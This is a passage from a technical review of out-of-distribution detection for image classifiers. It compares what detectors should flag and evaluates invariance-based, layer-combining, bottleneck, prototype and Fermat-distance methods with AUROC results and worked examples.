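| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

With Mahalanobis distance, a corrupted image of a known class looked more novel than a corrupted image of an unknown class in about 74 per cent of pairs. The order can reverse even if the distance between the two groups stays the same. Suppose the training data and the known images lie at 0 on a line, and the unknown images at 4. If snow shifts both groups of images by −5, the known images move to −5 and the unknown ones to −1, so they are still 4 units apart but the unknown images are now closer to the training data. The order does not always reverse, since on a network trained on CIFAR-100 the same corruptions lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance only from 0.700 to 0.592.

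Lee and colleagues found that the line joining the average features of the two groups still separated them well when the images were corrupted. Their method, DART, estimates this line from a stream of unlabelled images. It divides the images by softmax confidence, then repeatedly updates the centre of each group. In effect, it measures distance from current images rather than from the original training data.

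This works only if the unknown inputs resemble one another. DART's AUROC fell to 0.681 on a mix of all five unknown collections. The line may also partly reflect differences between image sources. With corrupted images, DART reached at least 0.93 on four of the collections but only 0.666 on ImageNet-O, whose images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet. But ImageNet-O's images were also chosen to fool classifiers, which could explain the low result.

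Networks show a similar loss on satellite images that have not been artificially corrupted. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEarthSensing*, trained networks on 94 classes of colour satellite images and tested them on images from other sources. Average performance fell by about 20 to 30 per cent when the viewing angle, height, resolution or time changed, and by about 30 to 40 per cent when the type of imagery changed, for instance to infrared.

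Xiang and colleagues infer that detectors often classify a changed appearance as a new class. This cannot fully explain the results on infrared images, because the known classes and the similar unknown classes were both in infrared, so infrared appearance did not distinguish them. The networks probably also extracted less useful features from infrared images.

### Three answers to what should count

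These results count as failures only if a detector should ignore changes in appearance, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Some want a detector to flag any change of distribution, others only new classes, and others the inputs the model will get wrong. The table applies each aim to a classifier of cats and dogs trained on daytime photographs.

| Input and prediction | Flag any change | Flag new classes | Flag errors |
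|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime dog, labelled "cat" | No | No | Yes |
| Night-time dog, labelled "dog" | Yes | No | No |
| Night-time dog, labelled "cat" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Daytime aeroplane, labelled "dog" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to the conditions in which it was tested, which is a reason to flag any change. The classifier may correctly label one image of a dog at night, but if nobody has tested it on night images, its error rate on them is unknown. An alarm needs no labels and can prompt a test before errors accumulate.

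Karmacharya and colleagues adopt this aim when they treat corrupted and restyled ImageNet images as out-of-distribution. Their score had the best average result both at detecting these images and at detecting new classes. In a full-spectrum test, flagging a restyled image of a known class would count as an error.

Every new photograph differs from the training data in some way, so someone still has to decide which differences are large enough or relevant. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a collection containing 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is about a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A density model would then rate every dog as far more unusual than every cat if it distinguishes breeds, but not if it distinguishes only cats from dogs.

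A model of the whole distribution can also miss changes. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.258 for detecting corrupted ImageNet images by their low likelihood under a generative model. The model therefore usually assigned higher likelihood to the corrupted images than to the originals.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue for flagging only new classes. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and a system that rejects every altered image makes no use of the classifier's ability to handle such images. Flagging new classes also helps engineers find categories to add to the training data.

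However, their formal definition of OOD does not exclude the blurry dog. Under this definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Blurry dogs meet this condition if the training distribution contains no blurry pictures. The researchers use a separate rule to count them as familiar, which is that their label is familiar. It can also be unclear which labels are new, as with the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.

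A detector that aims to flag errors doesn't have to decide what counts as new. Wrong answers cause the harm, whether the input is an aeroplane, a dog at night or an ambiguous daytime photograph, and correct answers usually need no alarm. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, adding the altered images lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy on known classes from 76 to 54 per cent. Its accuracy on the altered images alone must have been lower still, so many of the alarms that the test counts as false would have prevented mistakes.

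Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested the same scores on the same images under both of the narrower aims. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.464, worse than chance, at separating new classes from sketches of known ones. Its AUROC was 0.768 when misclassified sketches also counted as inputs to flag. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.307 to 0.510 between the two tasks, so it detected errors poorly too.

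A score can also get better at detecting new classes while getting worse at detecting errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs and new classes, replacing softmax confidence with the largest class score raised the AUROC for new classes from 0.798 to 0.805 but lowered the AUROC for errors from 0.869 to 0.841. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced this to familiar photographs that the network had misclassified. Under the new score, these photographs counted as more familiar, which is an improvement if the aim is to find new classes, but the new classes did not count as more novel.

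Flagging errors groups together problems that need different remedies. More training data may help with images of dogs at night but not with a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8. The inputs that should be flagged also change whenever engineers retrain the model, and a correct answer can be luck. Softmax confidence flags errors well partly because it responds to ambiguity, which distance from the training data does not measure. A hospital could therefore use style statistics to detect that a scanner has changed and softmax confidence to refer doubtful scans to a doctor. It would still need another method to detect a new disease that the network represents much like one from its training data.

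## Methods that try to keep both properties

A detector that flags a new disease without flagging every new scanner needs features that ignore the scanner but still separate the diseases. Designers can list the irrelevant changes in advance, measure novelty in layers that have not yet discarded much information, or let the training labels determine which differences the features keep.

### Orbit distance

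Suppose two identical sensors report the values 3 and 1, and it doesn't matter which sensor reported which value. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) describe the same state, yet their Euclidean distance is 2.83. Orbit distance corrects this. The orbit of an input contains every version of it that the irrelevant transformations can produce, here both orders of the two values. The orbit distance between x and y is

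d_G(x, y) = the smallest value of ‖x − gy‖ over all irrelevant transformations g.

The orbit distance between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 0. The Euclidean distance between (3, 1) and (1, 5) is 4.47, but swapping the coordinates of the second pair gives (5, 1), which is 2 units from (3, 1), so the orbit distance is 2.

Sorting reproduces this distance exactly. Let h(x) list the values of x from largest to smallest. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have the features (3, 1), and (1, 5) has the features (5, 1), which are 2 units from (3, 1). This works for any two lists because matching large values with large ones minimises the sum of squared differences. If a ≥ b and c ≥ d, matching a with d and b with c instead of a with c and b with d increases the squared distance by 2(a − b)(c − d), which is never negative.

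Sorting is therefore exactly invariant to reordering and has a distortion of 1 under orbit distance. Exact invariance rules out a positive L1 under Euclidean distance, but not under orbit distance, which is 0 between any two inputs that sorting maps to the same output.

A Gaussian process that receives the sorted values has both properties. With the kernel exp(−d²/2) and one noise-free training example at (3, 1), its variance is 0 at (1, 3) and 0.98 at (1, 5). Without sorting, the variance at (1, 3) would be almost 1, so the model would treat the swapped readings as new.

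### Invariant maps that lose distances

Some other invariant maps merge different orbits or shrink the distances between them. The sum of two values is invariant to their order, but it is 4 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2). Using the sum and the product as two features separates all the orbits, but it can still shrink distances without limit. The inputs (0.01, −0.01) and (0, 0) have an orbit distance of 0.014, but their features are only 0.0001 apart.

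Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023) prove in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* that smooth maps have this problem in general. For a finite group of transformations, an invariant map with a positive L1 cannot be differentiable at any input that one of the transformations leaves unchanged. Swapping leaves (2, 2) unchanged. Unlike the sum and the product, sorting has a kink there, because a first value that rises past 2 moves from second place to first.

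They also show that if h has a distortion of c under orbit distance, the training example with the nearest features is at most c times as far away, in orbit distance, as the truly nearest one. The lowest possible distortion depends on the transformations. It is 1 for reordering, about 1.41 for flipping the sign of the whole input (as in a photographic negative, if mid-grey is 0), and about 1.53 for quarter turns of a plane.

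Max filters are a more general way to build such maps. A max filter compares an input with a fixed template and keeps the best match over all the transformations. For (3, 1), the template (1, 0) gives 3, the larger entry, and the template (1, 1) gives 4, the sum. Subtracting 3 from 4 gives the smaller entry, so the two results determine the sorted pair. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* that max filters followed by a suitable linear map reach a distortion of 1 for every finite group generated by reflections, including the group of reorderings.

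*Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (Tsoukanis, 2026) shows why the linear map matters by calculating the distortion of random templates without it. If the sign of each coordinate is irrelevant, taking absolute values has a distortion of 1, but the distortion of random max filters on 100 coordinates approaches about 13 as one adds templates. If the order of the coordinates is irrelevant, the distortion of random max filters grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of coordinates, so an input with four times as many coordinates has about eight times the distortion. Tsoukanis also proves that, within a broad class of maps made of linear pieces, any map that separates all orbits has a positive L1. But L1 can be tiny, so separating the orbits is not enough to make a map useful for measuring novelty.

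Sorting is harder for vectors, such as the points of a laser scan, because they have no natural order. *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (2025) sorts them along many directions, which gives a bi-Lipschitz map if the number of directions grows with the square of the number of points. According to Tsoukanis, the distortion of such maps grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. Cahill and colleagues (2023) prove that no bi-Lipschitz map to ordinary feature vectors, even infinitely long ones, exists for infinite sequences of vectors with three or more coordinates.

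### When the nuisances form no group

These results assume that the irrelevant transformations form a group, which means that each has an inverse and that applying any two in succession is also irrelevant. This assumption is restrictive. In the earlier example, a 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn, so if every rotation is irrelevant, the orbit distance between the two digits is 0.

Limiting the invariance to rotations of up to 30 degrees does not solve the problem, because six 30-degree rotations make a half turn, which turns a 6 into a 9. If a network gives every image the same features before and after a 30-degree rotation, it also gives the 6 and the 9 the same features. Features that separate the two digits can therefore be only approximately invariant to small rotations.

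Other nuisances break the assumptions. An object in front of the camera hides pixels that no inverse can recover from the image. Changing the contrast has an inverse but does not preserve distances. If every contrast were allowed, one could fade any two photographs to almost uniform grey, so the orbit distance between them would be 0.

Even when the transformations suit the theory, finding the smallest distance can take too long. Trying every combination of 1,024 shifts, 360 rotations and 10 sizes would require about 3.7 million comparisons for one pair of images. Tangent distance is a faster approximation, which *Clustering and Bayesian network for image of faces classification* (2012) credits to Simard in the early 1990s. Small transformations of an image form a curved surface in the space of all images. Tangent distance replaces this surface with a flat one that touches it at the original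 image, which makes the smallest distance easy to compute.

For example, rotating the point (1, 0) about the origin traces a circle, and the flat replacement is the vertical line through (1, 0). After a turn of 10 degrees, the point is 0.174 from where it started but only 0.015 from the line, close to the correct orbit distance of 0. After a turn of 90 degrees, it is 1 unit from the line, although its orbit distance is still 0. Tangent distance can also be too small. The point (1, 1.73) lies on the line, so its tangent distance is 0, but it is twice as far from the origin as (1, 0), so its orbit distance is 1.

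*A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) tested tangent distance on geometrically altered handwritten digits, among other images, and found that its classification performance closely followed how well it aligned the images. This supports using tangent distance to recognise known classes under modest changes, but the support for using orbit distance as a novelty score comes mainly from proofs.

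With orbit and tangent distance, the designer lists the changes to ignore. An irrelevant change missing from the list still raises the score, and the detector misses any novelty that consists of a listed change. For example, if the values 3 and 1 are the changes in a patient's temperature yesterday and today, sorting them to ignore their order hides whether the fever is rising faster or slowing down.

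### Combining the layers of one network

A designer who cannot list the nuisances can use a network's earlier layers, because networks discard information gradually. Benkert and colleagues propose TULIP, which leaves the last layer free to become invariant. It attaches a small classifier with an approximate Gaussian process output layer to each of several intermediate layers, and trains these classifiers together with the main network. The main network makes the prediction, and the novelty score is a weighted average of the small classifiers' uncertainties.

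To choose the weights, they set aside 10 per cent of the training images and ignore their labels. They count how often the predicted class changes from one small classifier to the next, use this count to divide the images into certain and uncertain groups, and fit the weights to predict which group each image belongs to. The method therefore needs no examples of unfamiliar images. Using only the earliest layers gave poor scores, which they attribute to the large amount of irrelevant information there.

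The table gives AUROCs for 50-layer networks. The ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | SNGP | Ensemble | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
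| CIFAR-100, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.680 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.859 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.955 |

TULIP did best in five of the six tests. It was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. But every test includes a change in appearance, and two change only the appearance and keep the classes familiar. A score computed from earlier layers should do well on such tests because those layers retain information about blur and noise. The results do not show whether TULIP can detect a new class photographed in a familiar style.

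Another method adds small classifiers to a finished network. Benkert and colleagues did this with a 101-layer ImageNet network, which kept its accuracy of 72.6 per cent while its AUROC for detecting corrupted images rose from 0.867 to 0.885.

### Whether the combined layers preserve distance

Benkert and colleagues support the method with a proposition. Let dₗ be the distance between two inputs' features in layer l. If the first layer never gives different inputs the same features, they state, there are weights rₗ for which

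Σ rₗ · dₗ(x, x′) = d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the inputs. The proof writes each dₗ as the input distance multiplied by the stretching factors of all the layers up to l. It then chooses weights that make the weighted sum of these products equal to 1. But the stretching factors depend on the pair of inputs, so the weights do too.

For a single pair of inputs, it is trivial to choose layer weights that make the weighted sum of feature distances equal the input distance. If the inputs are 10 units apart and their first-layer features are 2 units apart, a weight of 5 on the first layer and 0 on the others works. A detector needs one set of weights for all pairs, and in general none exists. Suppose the first layer halves the second coordinate and the next layer changes nothing. Moving 1 unit along the first coordinate changes each layer's features by 1, so the weights must add up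 to 1, but moving 1 unit along the second changes each by 0.5, so the weights must add up to 2.

A weaker guarantee holds if the weights are fixed and positive. The sum is then at least the first layer's distance times its weight, so a collapse in later layers cannot reduce it to 0. If the first layer is bi-Lipschitz, the sum also has a positive lower bound relative to the input distance. However, TULIP averages uncertainties from small classifiers rather than layer distances. Those classifiers can also discard information, so the support for TULIP comes from its experiments.

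### No single best layer

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well each layer of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 detects unfamiliar images. They applied the energy formula, which normally combines the class scores, to the values in each layer. They tested image collections similar to CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and dissimilar ones, including digits and textures. For each collection, they used the test labels to select the best hidden layer, which a real detector could not do.

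| Score | Similar collections | Dissimilar collections |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores only | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with test labels | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 0.818 | 0.862 |

The best hidden layers contained useful information, but all three ways of combining the layers without test labels did worse than the class scores alone. The best layer also varied with the kind of change. Early layers detected corrupted images well, while the best layers for detecting new classes tended to be later. In some layers that worked well, unfamiliar images had lower energy than familiar ones, so deciding whether high or low energy meant that an image was new also required test labels.

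TULIP may succeed where these combinations failed because it trains a classifier at each layer, so the labels help determine what each score responds to. Guglielmo and Masana also propose a different remedy, training each convolutional layer to assign low energy to familiar images and high energy to a collection of known outliers. The choice of outliers then partly determines what counts as new.

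In methods based on intermediate layers, the architecture and training determine what each layer keeps, and the weights determine how much each layer counts. Nobody specifies which differences are irrelevant. These methods cannot detect anything that all the layers they use have lost. They can also miss a new object made of familiar parts. For example, a fox has fur, ears and a tail like the cats and dogs in the training data, so its early features may look ordinary, and later layers may place it among the dogs.

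### The distance-aware bottleneck

A third group of methods measures distance in a representation that the task has shaped. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) introduces the distance-aware bottleneck, which compresses the training data to a small set of learned centroids. The method represents each input and each centroid as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point.

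The method measures the distance from an input to a centroid with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means m and m′, it is

(m − m′)² / (2σ²).

If the means are 3 units apart, the divergence is 4.5 when σ is 1 and 1.125 when σ is 2, so the same gap gives a smaller divergence when the distributions are wider. The divergence is not a metric, because swapping the two distributions can change its value.

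The training loss has two parts. One rewards features that predict the label. The other penalises both the inputs' distance from the centroids and the amount of information needed to specify which centroid represents each input. Training alternates between updating the network, assigning inputs to centroids and moving the centroids. The novelty score is an input's average divergence from the centroids, weighted towards the closest ones.

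Apostolopoulou and colleagues tested this with ten centroids and only eight features per image. The table shows AUROCs for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, including each score's AUROC for identifying the network's mistakes.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues' method | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.632 |
| SNGP | 0.971 | 0.908 | 0.897 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.951 |
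| Distance-aware bottleneck | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.930 |

The new method reached 95.9 per cent accuracy without spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty, compared with 96.2 for an ordinary network. Compression alone does not explain the result, because an earlier bottleneck method with ten components scored only 0.715 on house numbers and 0.663 on CIFAR-100. The new method uses the full distribution for each input instead of random samples from it, and updates centroid assignments in a separate step.

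On ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained the bottleneck on top of a pretrained 50-layer network. The AUROC for detecting ImageNet-O was 0.732 when they left the network unchanged and 0.743 when they trained it further, so its features already contained most of the information that the score used. An ensemble scored only 0.642, but ImageNet-O consists of images chosen to fool classifiers, which puts the ensemble's score at a disadvantage because it is based on softmax probabilities.

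The training labels determine which differences are irrelevant here, because a difference that does not help predict the label only adds to the penalty. A model trained on cats and dogs may still place an aeroplane far from every centroid, but its training does not require it to.

### Prototypes without a Lipschitz constraint

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, also drop the constraint on input distances. They train 64 or 256 reference vectors, called prototypes, and replace an input's features with a list of values based on its cosine similarity to each prototype. A classifier like van Amersfoort and colleagues' then measures the distance from this list to the class centres. Two extra loss terms aim to keep the prototypes apart and to prevent the network from relying on only one of them. (The printed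 formula for the first term has the wrong sign, and minimising it would pull the prototypes together.)

The paper claims that this representation preserves distances, but its proposition gives only an upper bound on how far apart two inputs' lists of similarities can be. A network that gives every input the same list satisfies any such bound. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so the features (1, 2) and (10, 20) produce the same list, and the distance between lists has no positive lower bound in terms of the distance between features. The upper bound also fails near zero. The features (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost identical, but their similarities to the prototype (1, 0) are 1 and 0.

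The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. With 256 prototypes, the new method distinguished CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.928 for an ordinary network. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.829, 0.821 and 0.763. On the chatbot requests in CLINC, the new method and SNGP both scored 0.969. A network can therefore match SNGP on these tests without spectral normalisation, but neither the house numbers nor CLINC isolates small changes of meaning.

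As with the bottleneck, the labels determine most of what the features keep. The prototypes also prevent the method from recognizing an input as new when its feature vector differs from those of familiar inputs only in length.

### Distances that follow the shape of the data

The centroids and prototypes summarise each class with a few reference points, which may describe a long, curved cluster badly. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) instead measures distance along paths through the training data. Fermat distance is the smallest total over these paths when the length of each step between training points is raised to a power α before adding.

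Suppose the two ends of a crescent-shaped cluster are 10 units apart in a straight line and 15 units apart along the curve, with training points 1 unit apart. If α is 3, a direct jump between the ends adds 10³ = 1,000 to the distance, while the steps along the curve add 15 × 1³ = 15. Two points are therefore close if a dense trail of examples connects them. The path from a new input starts with a jump to a training point, so if the input is 2 units from the data, that jump adds at least 2³ = 8.

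The method turns these distances into a score using lens depth. An input's lens depth in a class is the share of pairs of training examples from that class for which the input is no further from either example than the two examples are from each other. Inputs in the middle of a class have a high depth, and inputs far from it have a depth of 0. An input's score is its highest depth in any class, and a low score means the input is unfamiliar.

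The method uses the final features of an already trained network, so it does not affect the network's predictions. The next table compares AUROCs for this score and Mahalanobis distance on the same networks, which do not use spectral normalisation. For the last two rows, the researchers left one class out of training and treated it as new.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis distance | Lens depth with Fermat distance |
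|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.945 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, one class left out | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| Handwritten digits, one class left out | 0.898 | 0.969 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the new class comes from the same collection as the familiar ones and differs from them mainly in meaning. Lens depth had its largest advantage there, which suggests that the shape of the clusters matters most when new inputs lie close to familiar ones. But with a Wide ResNet and spectral normalisation, Mukhoti and colleagues' density score did better on house numbers, reaching 0.979 compared with 0.939 for lens depth.

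The distance between two inputs depends on both the network's features and the density of the training data. If the network gives a new disease the same features as a familiar one, measuring distance along paths through the training data cannot separate them.

Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when one class forms two separate clusters. On a line, the depth of an input is the share of pairs of examples that it lies between. Suppose half of a class lies near −5 and half near +5. An input at 0, in the empty gap, lies between about half of all pairs, so its depth is about 0.5. An input in the middle of the cluster near +5 has a quarter of the examples on one side and three quarters on the other, so its depth is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.38. The gap is therefore scored as more familiar than the training data, as it is under Liu and colleagues' averaged definition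 of distance awareness.
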